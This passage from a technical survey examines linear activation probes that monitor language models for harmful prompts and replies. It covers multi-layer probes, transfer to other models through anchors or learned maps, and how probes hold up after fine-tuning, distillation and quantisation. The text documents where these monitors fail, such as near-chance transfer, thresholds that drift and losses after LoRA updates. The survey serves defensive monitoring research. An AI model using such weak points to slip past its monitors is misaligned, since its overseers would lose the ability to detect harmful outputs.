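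Reading several layers added 5.5 points on benchmarks the probe had trained on and 3.1 on held-out ones. Without ASSEBench, the average held-out gain would be 1.6 points. AgentDojo is the clearest example of the risk that the gain won't transfer to new data. The extra layers added almost 12 points there when the probe had trained on other AgentDojo trajectories, but lowered its score by 2.6 points when it had not.

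Jiao and Anderson also tried an ensemble that averages the scores of several fitted probes. It scored 85.4% on familiar benchmarks, close to the multi-layer probe, but only 63.3% on held-out ones, where it lost nearly all of its advantage over the single probe.

In Sim and Park's study of prompts, described earlier, fitted linear boundaries from all layers beat the best single layer by 4.7 points of AUROC on unseen benchmarks, compared with 1.3 points on familiar ones. The two studies differ in task, metric and how they combine layers, so it isn't clear which of these explains their different results. Neither study tests live generation.

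A third method, Sentinel, also combines probe signals from different layers. It reads hidden states before generation starts. Liu, He and colleagues tested it on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Individual layers separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy. Under adversarial attacks, Sentinel stayed above 94%, while the baselines fell by 32%. It also missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did.

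These results are strong, but comparisons with refusals and Llama Guard don't show how much the extra layers help. The comparison with refusals is also fair only if both methods have the same false-alarm rate.

### What the extra layers cost

The monitor adds little computation if it reads the model that is already generating the text. SIREN's classifier for Qwen3-4B has 14 million weights, so each decision takes roughly 28 million operations, about 1/300 of the roughly 8 billion the model needs to process a token. During generation, SIREN can keep a running sum for each selected dimension instead of storing every past state. However, the serving software must extract states from every layer, which takes more work to build and maintain than a hook at one layer.

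If SIREN instead runs on a separate model, that model has to process the whole text. Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model of the same size would still need about four times as much computation as SIREN, because it has to generate a four-token verdict. Their formula appears to count reading the 128-token input as no more computation than generating one token. If it counted each input token the same as a generated token, the difference would shrink to a few per cent. The guard would still be slower, because it has to generate its tokens one after another.

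Overfitting is the more serious risk. A single-layer linear probe has few weights and perhaps two settings to choose, whereas SIREN's MLP has millions of weights. Jiao and colleagues must also set the penalty, the share of dimensions to keep, and the MLP's size and training, which they do partly through an automated search of 32 trials. They found that results changed by less than 0.1 points when they widened the range of penalties, and that performance was fairly stable when they kept between 60% and 90% of the total probe weight. Both checks used familiar datasets, so they don't test whether the same settings suit new ones.

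Another of their experiments shows that combining good classifiers can produce a worse detector. They trained a small MLP to combine the outputs of SIREN classifiers on different models. The best combination, of three models, scored 87.7%, one point above the best single model. But combining Qwen3-4B (86.7% alone) with Llama-3.1-8B (86.3% alone) gave only 85.2%, even on familiar benchmarks. The same could happen when an MLP combines layers, so a multi-layer probe should replace the best single-layer probe only if it scores higher on unseen datasets.

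## Can a probe fitted on one model be used on another?

A probe's weights are nearly useless on an independently trained model, but two methods can translate the probe for that model without new harm labels. One describes each text by its distance to a shared set of examples, and the other learns a map between the two models' hidden states. On harm data, translated probes usually rank texts less accurately than probes trained on the new model, and on a few models they do little better than chance.

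Studies of harm probes often do not test whether a probe fitted on one model works on another. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, but acknowledges that it has not validated transfer to other models.

### Why the old weights fail

A probe fitted on one model often can't be applied to another because their hidden states differ in size. A probe for Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 weights, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. When two models have the same width, the probe produces a score, but its weights were fitted to the first model's coordinates, which differ from the second's.

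A model's output does not determine the coordinates of its hidden states. If we rotate every vector that a trained model's layers write into the residual stream, and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream, all the hidden states change but the model writes exactly the same text. The normalisation steps need a small adjustment, which can also be built into the matrices. Two models trained from different random weights can therefore end up with different coordinates even if they learn the same things.

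Suppose model B's states are a rotated copy of model A's, so that $h_B = Q h_A$ for some rotation matrix $Q$. The correct probe for B is $Q w_A$, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. The old weights give

$$w_A \cdot h_B = (Q^\top w_A) \cdot h_A$$

which is the score that A's states would get from a probe pointing along $Q^\top w_A$. If the rotation is arbitrary, so is that direction. The squared components of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages $1/d$, and a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016, less than one degree from a right angle.

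If both classes spread equally in every direction, $d'$ shrinks by the same factor. A probe with a $d'$ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98 on the model it was fitted on would have a $d'$ of about 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.51 on the rotated model.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They trained linear probes on generated-token states at layer 25 of one model and applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUROC across two harm datasets and both transfer directions was 0.497.

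Individual AUROCs can be much further from 0.5 than the average. In the same test on multiple-choice trivia questions, they averaged 0.480 but ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. One likely reason is that real hidden states vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. An arbitrary probe can pick up one of those directions, which may happen to correlate with the label, either positively or negatively. A single good score on a new model is therefore weak evidence that a copied probe works there.

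The argument assumes that the two models were trained independently. Models descended from the same base keep most of its coordinates. Tsatsos found that the safety direction rotated by up to 35° in two kinds of successor model (a cosine similarity of at least 0.82), and that the probe fitted on the original model still worked.

### Describing a text by its angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid the coordinates altogether, using a method that Moschella and colleagues introduced for encoder models in 2023. They pick $k$ example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe any other text $x$ by the angle between its hidden state and each anchor's:

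$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This gives one number per anchor, whatever the model's width. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can take the same list from another model as input, because each position in the list refers to the same example text in both.

Rotation has no effect on the list, since

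$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\, v = u\cdot v$$

and the lengths of $u$ and $v$ stay the same too. In two dimensions, take a text at (3, 1) and anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles are about 18° and 72°. A quarter turn moves the text to (−1, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the angles are still 18° and 72°. An ordinary probe that reads the first coordinate would have gone from 3 to −1.

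Multiplying all of a model's states by the same positive number also leaves the angles unchanged. Stretching the states in one direction, or adding the same vector to all of them, changes them. Anchors can therefore fully correct for a rotation but not for every difference between two models.

The description above still requires matching layers, because someone has to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to the old one. The all-layer version removes that decision. It joins the states from every layer into one long vector,

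$$g(x) = \big(h_0(x),\, h_1(x),\, \dots,\, h_{L-1}(x)\big)$$

and measures the angles between these long vectors. Models of different depths have vectors of different lengths, but the list of angles always has $k$ entries.

The layers don't count equally in this angle. Its cosine is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell h_\ell(x)\cdot h_\ell(a)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a)\|}$$

so a layer whose states are ten times as long can contribute a hundred times as much. Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers, and hidden states tend to grow with depth, so the later layers probably dominate. Even so, probes that used a single relative depth, selected on validation data, did not consistently beat the all-layer version.

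### How well anchored probes detect harmful replies

The harm test uses six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from ToxicChat, and the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled the replies. The 600 training prompts from each dataset served as that dataset's anchors. Bakker and Louizos took the anchors' states at the end of the prompt. For the monitored replies, they computed the angles at every generated token and averaged them over the reply. These results therefore concern output monitoring, though on finished replies.

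Bakker and Louizos treated each of the six models in turn as the new model and tested the other models' five probes on it. The table shows the average result for the five probes and the result for one selected probe. They selected the probe that did best on the old models it was not fitted on, so the selection used no labels from the new model.

| | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary probe trained on the new model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
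| AUROC, anchored probe trained on the new model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| AUROC, transferred probe, average | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| AUROC, transferred probe, selected | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Recall at 10% false alarms, anchored probe trained on the new model | 82.0% | 65.9% |
| Recall at 10% false alarms, transferred probe, selected | 63.5% | 53.0% |

Switching to anchors lowers AUROC only slightly on a single model. Transferring the probe to another model lowers it by a further 8.5 points on BeaverTails and 3.9 on ToxicChat. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, but this is an average over the two datasets, and the figure for BeaverTails alone is 81%. The loss on BeaverTails looks larger when measured by $d'$, which falls by a third, from about 2.3 to 1.6, or by recall, which drops by 18.5 points.

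The pair of models on which direct reuse failed shows how much the anchors contribute:

| Dataset | Direction | Old weights | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama to Mistral | 0.558 | 0.829 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral to Llama | 0.487 | 0.429 |
| ToxicChat | Llama to Mistral | 0.497 | 0.895 |
| ToxicChat | Mistral to Llama | 0.444 | 0.824 |

Three of the four results are good, but the Mistral probe ranked Llama's BeaverTails replies slightly worse than chance. It also transferred poorly to most other models on this dataset. Under the guard labels, 12.2% of Mistral's BeaverTails replies were unsafe, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the other five models. Bakker and Louizos point out that this difference can't explain the failure by itself, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unsafe replies are.

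The kind of reply may matter more than the number. If Mistral often goes along with harmful requests, its probe can do well by detecting a dangerous topic. Llama may refuse requests on the same topics. Refusals are safe, but the probe would score them higher than harmful replies. This is a guess, but scoring Llama's refusals separately would test it.

Similarity between models was a poor predictor of how well a probe transferred. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.849 when moved between models of the same family and 0.808 across families, and similarity in model size made no difference.

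A nonlinear probe, an MLP trained on anchor angles, had an average AUROC of only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on ToxicChat when applied to a new model, because the angles there had a different average and spread. Rescaling the angles with statistics from the new model's anchors raised the scores to 0.765 and 0.780. Rescaling changed the linear probes' scores by only about one point.

### Three models from other families

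Bakker and Louizos then applied the selected probes to three models they had not used in the selection. "Own probe" in the table is an anchored probe trained on the new model. The last column gives the standard error over three repetitions.

| New model | Dataset | Unsafe replies | Own probe | Transferred probe | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 1.0% | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.030 |
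| OLMo-3-7B | ToxicChat | 9.0% | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 4.8% | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.075 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ToxicChat | 11.8% | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.114 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 1.5% | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.126 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ToxicChat | 10.3% | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.038 |

The BeaverTails figures are based on very few unsafe replies. Each test set has 200 replies, of which on average about two were unsafe for OLMo, three for GPT-OSS and ten for Gemma. One OLMo test had none, so Bakker and Louizos had to leave it out of the average. When a test has three unsafe replies, ranking one of them near the bottom can lower AUROC by up to a third.

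Scarcity isn't the whole explanation, though, because ToxicChat supplied roughly 20 unsafe replies per test and transfer to Gemma was still 14 points worse than training on Gemma. The large standard error suggests the result depends heavily on the data split, the anchors or the selected probe. But for GPT-OSS on ToxicChat, the model's own probe reached only 0.731, so most of the weakness was there before any transfer.

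### Changing the model and the dataset together

A developer who moves a monitor to a new model will often face new data too. Bakker and Louizos tested this by training probes on one dataset and model and testing them on the other dataset and a different model. The anchors came from the training dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the anchored probes in each case.

| Tested on | Same model and dataset | New model only | New dataset only | Both new |
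|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

Changing the dataset lowered performance on ToxicChat far more than changing the model did. A probe trained on BeaverTails lost 17 points when it was tested on ToxicChat with the same model, and another five when the model changed as well. Anchors don't prevent the loss from changing datasets. With the model unchanged, ordinary probes averaged 0.783 over the two dataset changes and anchored probes averaged 0.779.

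One possible cause is that the BeaverTails anchors don't resemble ToxicChat's real conversations. The average distance from a ToxicChat example to its nearest BeaverTails anchor was 1.209 radians, compared with 1.182 in the other direction, which is a small difference. Bakker and Louizos tried a mixed set of anchors, half from each dataset, with no labels. In the weak direction, this raised recall at 10% false alarms from 24.9% to 35.5%. But it lowered the average AUROC over both directions from 0.750 to 0.704, so it isn't a general solution. (These anchors used the average state of each model's reply to the anchor prompt.)

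### Learning a map between two models

The second method keeps the old coordinates and learns how to convert the new ones into them. Developers run the same unlabelled texts through both models and save the pairs of hidden states. They then fit a matrix and an offset that predict A's state from B's, usually by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat h_A = M_{B\to A}\, h_B + b_{B\to A}$$

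The old probe can score the predicted state. Multiplying out gives a probe that reads B directly:

$$w_A\cdot \hat h_A + c \;=\; \underbrace{(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)}_{w_{A\to B}}\cdot\, h_B \;+\; w_A\cdot b_{B\to A} + c$$

The transferred probe has weights $w_{A\to B} = M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$ and a new constant. The constant shifts all scores equally, so it does not affect AUROC, but without it the old threshold would be in the wrong place.

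Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, emphasise that transferring a probe from model A to model B requires the map from B back to A, not the one from A to B. If B stores a feature at ten times A's scale, B's probe needs a tenth of the weight to produce the same score, but applying the A-to-B map to the weights would multiply them by ten. The two calculations give the same answer when the map is a pure rotation.

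When the map is fitted by ridge regression, moving A's probe through it gives exactly the same weights as training a new linear probe on B, with the same penalty, to predict the scores that A's probe assigns to the same texts. The new probe therefore also reproduces the old one's errors. For example, if A's probe responds to instructional phrasing instead of harm, an accurate map will carry that over to B.

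### Why a linear map might be enough

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* offers a theoretical reason to expect a linear relation, at least at the last layer. Suppose two models have the same width and assign the same score to every possible next token on every text. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the matrices that turn last-layer states into those scores, then

$$U_B h_B = U_A h_A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_B = U_B^{+} U_A\, h_A$$

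Here $U_B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes $U_B$ if its columns are linearly independent. Lee and Kondor show that with output biases, the states are related by a linear map plus a constant offset. They also prove that if the mean squared distance between the models' scores is $\varepsilon^2$, the best linear map predicts B's states with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $U_B$. If $\sigma$ is small, some directions in the hidden state barely affect the output, and the models' states can differ a lot along those directions.

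The theorem doesn't cover the usual case. Models from different families have different vocabularies and give different answers, and most monitors read an intermediate layer, where two models with equal outputs need not have linearly related states. Lee and Kondor say that deeper inside the network the relation may be only approximate or of another kind. Experiments are needed to find out whether linear maps work there.

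### Moving harm probes from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, for five broad concepts and six BeaverTails harm categories, and moved them to other models using unlabelled pairs. They stacked the 11 probes into a matrix, kept only the directions that at least one probe uses, and learned to predict those instead of aligning the full hidden states. The next table shows AUROC for the four concepts related to harm. The last column is a control in which the target model has random weights.

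| Concept | Qwen-7B, original | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-Coder-7B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content (BeaverTails) | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

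Probes moved between Qwen models lost little performance in most cases. On BeaverTails, the score on Mistral was also close to the original, but a model with random weights reached 0.632 on the same dataset. Random layers still preserve information about which words a text contains, so word choice may account for part of the score.

When the jailbreak probe was transferred to Mistral, its AUROC fell 30 points to 0.669, the lowest of the five concepts on that model. Lee and Kondor therefore describe the probes as partly portable, and don't claim that every transferred monitor is good enough to deploy without further validation.

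More unlabelled pairs improved the transfer, as expected, because the regression must estimate one weight for each of several thousand dimensions and relies heavily on the penalty when it has fewer pairs than dimensions. Labelled examples from the new model helped less. On toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labelled examples from the new model, and adding 25 labelled examples rarely improved them.

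Lee and Kondor also had each target model write eight replies to every prompt, and chose the one that the transferred probes rated best. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. The chosen reply was a refusal for 6.0% of harmless prompts on Qwen-3B and 5.0% on Mistral. The probes therefore carry some usable information about replies, but choosing the best of eight is easier than deciding whether a single reply should trigger an alarm.

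### Knowing in advance which probes will transfer

If an alignment keeps only the directions that the original probes read, a probe added later may depend on directions the alignment discarded. Lee and Kondor measure this with the in-span fraction, the share of a new probe's direction that lies in the span of the directions already kept. They built a set of eight probes, held out three others, and compared the reduced alignment with a map of the full state.

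| Held-out concept | In-span fraction | Reduced, to Mistral | Full, to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harm | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

They present the lower scores as an advantage, because a developer can tell from a low in-span fraction, before deployment, that the alignment doesn't cover a concept. They call it a silent failure when a full-state map successfully transfers a probe for an uncovered concept to all three target models, and they count 5 such cases among 21 concepts.

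The name is misleading because those probes work. The full map did better than the reduced one on all three of these concepts, because the reduced map had discarded information. The in-span fraction reveals a gap in the set of probes, but it is weak evidence about whether the two models share the concept. A developer with a few labelled examples from the new model would do better to use the full map and test it.

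### Maps fitted on neutral text

A transfer test is easier if the texts used to fit the map include many harmful examples, because the regression can then learn from the old probe's scores on them. Sadeghi and Becker set a harder test by using only neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For every pairing of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, they fitted maps on 12,800 texts and used another 3,200 to choose the regression penalty. They took hidden states from a layer about 44% of the way through each model, at the last token of a text that the model had read, not generated.

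Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment, so their results bear on harm only by analogy. They measured how far the AUROC of the target model's own probe rose above chance, and the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of that margin in all twelve combinations of concept, source model and target model. They warn that this measure makes transfer look better than it is when the target's own probe is nearly perfect. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the target probe's $d'$.

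The difference matters for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 keeps 85% of its margin over chance, its AUROC drops to 0.90. If the scores are normally distributed, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate then falls from about 63% to about 30%.

The same maps transferred steering directions, which are vectors added to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour, less well than probes. The steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect after transfer, and in 11 of 12 cases the probe kept more. Two models can thus be similar enough for detecting a concept but not for controlling it.

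Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied an easier case in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using pairs of models from the same family trained on the same data. They learned maps between the two models' hidden states in both directions together, with a penalty when converting a state to the other model and back didn't recover the original. On eight text-classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to converted states from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the test didn't cover transfer between model families.

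Learning a map between models normally requires choosing a layer in each. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in one model and choose the layer in the other whose states correlate best with it. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead maps many layers to many layers at once, and tests this on a probe that detects made-up answers to trivia questions.

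### What each method needs from the new model

Neither method needs harm labels from the new model, but they differ in most other respects. The table uses the set-ups from Bakker and Louizos and from Sadeghi and Becker, and also includes training a new probe.

| | Anchors | Learned map | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts for the new model to process | 600 prompts | 16,000 neutral texts | 600 prompts, each with a generated reply |
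| Labels | None | None | One per reply |
| Old model | Not needed once the probe exists | Must process the same texts | Not needed |
| Layer matching | None in the all-layer version | One layer in each model | None, but someone must choose a layer |
| Work per generated token | 600 comparisons across all layers | One dot product | One dot product |

The comparisons with anchors add little computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, an all-layer vector has about 131,000 numbers, so 600 comparisons take about 79 million multiplications per token, roughly 1% of the model's own computation. Storing the anchors takes about 160 MB at 16 bits per number, and the serving software has to extract every layer's state. A learned map adds no computation or storage at run time, because the transferred probe is an ordinary linear probe.

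If the labels come from a guard model, training a new probe may be the better option. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment, it would take 600 replies and 600 guard verdicts to raise AUROC on BeaverTails from 0.864 to 0.949. Transfer is more attractive when people wrote the labels, when the data are too sensitive to share, or when the new model changes too often for repeated labelling. (Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones when the two researchers fine-tuned a model.)

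Neither study tests whether an alarm threshold set on one model still works on another. Even the recall figures at 10% false alarms use a threshold set on the new model's labelled replies. Anyone who transfers a monitor should expect to set the threshold again.

### Shared information is not shared coordinates

When a separate probe trained for each model scores well, each model's states contain the information, but the models may arrange it differently. Even if they arrange it identically, the coordinates can be completely different, as in the rotation example.

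To test whether two models arrange the same texts similarly, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the second model and tried to match the 600 anchors using only the distances between them. The procedure matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Probes that relied on these matches had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.832 with the true matches and 0.548 with random ones. Different models therefore place the same texts in similar patterns, but the similarity is weaker between model families. For ToxicChat, the procedure matched only 5.3% of the anchors correctly between families, and AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.846 with the true matches.

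The anchored probe can also fail to use information that is present. In another of their experiments, a probe reads the first 128 tokens of a maths solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on that model reached an AUROC of 0.787, while the transferred anchored probe reached 0.524. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in this test that sends each token through a selection of specialised sub-networks, which may or may not explain the gap.

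Transfer can work in only one direction. A probe for correct answers to exam questions, trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe reached only 0.505 on the smaller model, compared with 0.682 for the smaller model's own probe. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger model keeps the features that the smaller one uses, while the larger model's probe relies on distinctions that the smaller model lacks or encodes differently.

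No simple measurement reliably predicts which transfers will succeed. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in hidden states on the texts they tested, yet the probes worked well, because a map needs to preserve only one direction for a probe to work. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) moved probes for the importance of reasoning steps between models and found that accuracy fell, though less within the DeepSeek family. It notes that a map can reproduce the states with high cosine similarity and still miss the information the probe uses. For anchors, the correlation between how similarly two models arrange the examples and how much performance a probe keeps was 0.22 on BeaverTails and about zero on ToxicChat. Translating a probe saves training labels, but checking that it worked still requires labelled replies from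 the new model.

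## Does a probe keep working after its model is fine-tuned, distilled or quantised?

A probe usually keeps working after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. After fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC drops by between zero and about 15 points, depending on the study and on what the probe detects. The one study of distilled models found no clear loss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hidden states on the prompt.

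### Why an update is easier than a new model

Two independently trained models can use completely different coordinates for their hidden states. An updated model keeps most of the old model's coordinates, because it starts from the old weights and ordinary training doesn't reward rotating the whole residual stream. However, training can still shift or rotate the directions a probe depends on.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, 256 with eight bits or 16 with four. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

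$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ and $A$ have rank 16, the correction can shift the output of the matrix it is added to along at most 16 directions, though later layers can spread the shift into more directions. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on a quantised model.

An update's size, as well as its type, affects how far it moves a model's internal representations. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) found that four-bit quantisation moved them about three times as far as eight-bit on two of its three measures. With LoRA at a fixed rank, making the correction's initial scale 100 times larger raised the movement from 0.06% to 44.2%. These figures do not measure probe performance.

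### From base models to distilled and chat models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each base, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training the bases on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training data were XSTest's 450 prompts, with one group of related prompt types held out at a time for testing. The table shows AUROC on the held-out groups. "Own" is a new probe trained on the successor, and the angle is between the safety directions of the base and the successor. A model's safety direction is the difference between its mean hidden states for unsafe and safe prompts.

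| Base model | Base | Distilled: old probe | Own | Angle | Chat: old probe | Own | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

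The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. On OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on, AUROC changed by between −1.5 and +5.3 points. Small losses are still possible, because the confidence intervals for the distilled models on XSTest extend down to a loss of 4.5 points. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are somewhat too narrow.

Comparing the old probe's score on a successor model with its score on the base model also understates the performance lost by reusing it. Safe and unsafe prompts were slightly easier to separate in every successor, so retraining the probe would have gained 0.6 to 3.3 points on XSTest.

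The alarm threshold transferred less well. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's safe but harmful-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed this increase.

A text-only classifier doesn't need updating when the model changes, because its scores don't depend on the model. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.64, while the old probes scored 0.71 to 0.83 on the distilled models. The probes were still using information beyond the words after distillation, but their advantage was sometimes only about seven points.

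### How a probe can survive a 35° rotation

A linear probe's score depends only on the hidden state's component along the probe's weight vector $w$. If $\delta'$ is the difference between the two classes' mean hidden states in the updated model, the gap between their mean scores is $w\cdot\delta'$, so any part of $\delta'$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't contribute to the gap.

Suppose the class means in the old model differ by 2 units along one axis, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along that axis has a $d'$ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The update keeps this difference and adds a difference of 1.2 units along a second, perpendicular axis. This rotates the safety direction by 31°, but the old probe's AUROC is still 0.92. A new probe can use both axes, which raises $d'$ to 2.33 and AUROC to 0.95.

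In this example the old probe keeps 86% of the separation available in the new model, which is the cosine of 31°. Tsatsos derives the same rule for any two equal, round clouds of states:

$$d'_{\text{old probe}} = \cos\theta \; d'_{\text{own probe}}$$

For the distilled Llama model, whose own probe reached 0.930, the rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.89 for the old probe, and the measured value was 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the predicted 82% to 86%, possibly because some of the rotation was along directions that don't affect the probes' scores. But this pattern comes from four model pairs, and the chat models did not show it consistently.

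Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to safety. In a preliminary run, reinforcement learning alone barely changed the models' hidden states, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between old and new states. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points, but this is a weak test of whether a probe keeps working after a model changes, because the states were nearly the same.

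### Smaller updates with larger losses

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested twelve updates to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen. The LoRA updates trained the models to follow general instructions, behave more safely or remove personal information. Each linear probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. The study covered four detection tasks and trained each probe on five different samples of data, which gave 2,520 results in total.

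| Update | Median change in AUROC, points | Fell by 5 points or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 and NF4 | −0.2 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, GPTQ and AWQ | −0.6 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, W8A8 | −0.6 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantisation aims to preserve the model's outputs and so leaves its states nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the correction into the weights made almost no difference, as expected, because the calculation stays the same apart from rounding.

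The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. Bakker and Louizos used both methods on the same refusal data and found no consistent difference.

The task mattered almost as much as the update. This table covers all twelve updates, including quantisation.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change, points | Fell by 5 points or more | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms, points |
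|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −8.9 | 57.1% | −6.7 |
| Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix) | 0.946 | −2.4 | 35.9% | −10.0 |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic) | 0.983 | −1.4 | 21.0% | −11.7 |
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.993 | −0.5 | 7.9% | −3.3 |

Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so about half of the harmful-prompt probes must have lost at least five points after fine-tuning. The recall figures are imprecise because each test set has at most about 150 benign prompts, and a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one or two of them to be flagged. The published confidence intervals are too narrow because the five probes for each setting share most of their training data.

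In the 42 cases Duan checked, retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models' hidden states recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly changed how the hidden states encoded the information, without erasing it.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, without running the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measurements of the original hidden states. Duan compared them with a lookup table of average losses in similar cases. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

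| Missing from the predictor's training data | Lookup table | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The first two tests are easier than they look, because when LoRA was left out of training, the almost identical results for merged LoRA were still included, and vice versa. The gain was smallest for a new model, a case where a developer would especially want a forecast.

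The predictions can help decide which cases to check first. When only 30% of cases could be checked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation and the change in AUROC, but those changes were so small that there was little to predict.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

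Duan repaired probes by learning a map from the updated model's hidden states to the old model's. The same kind of map works between unrelated models.

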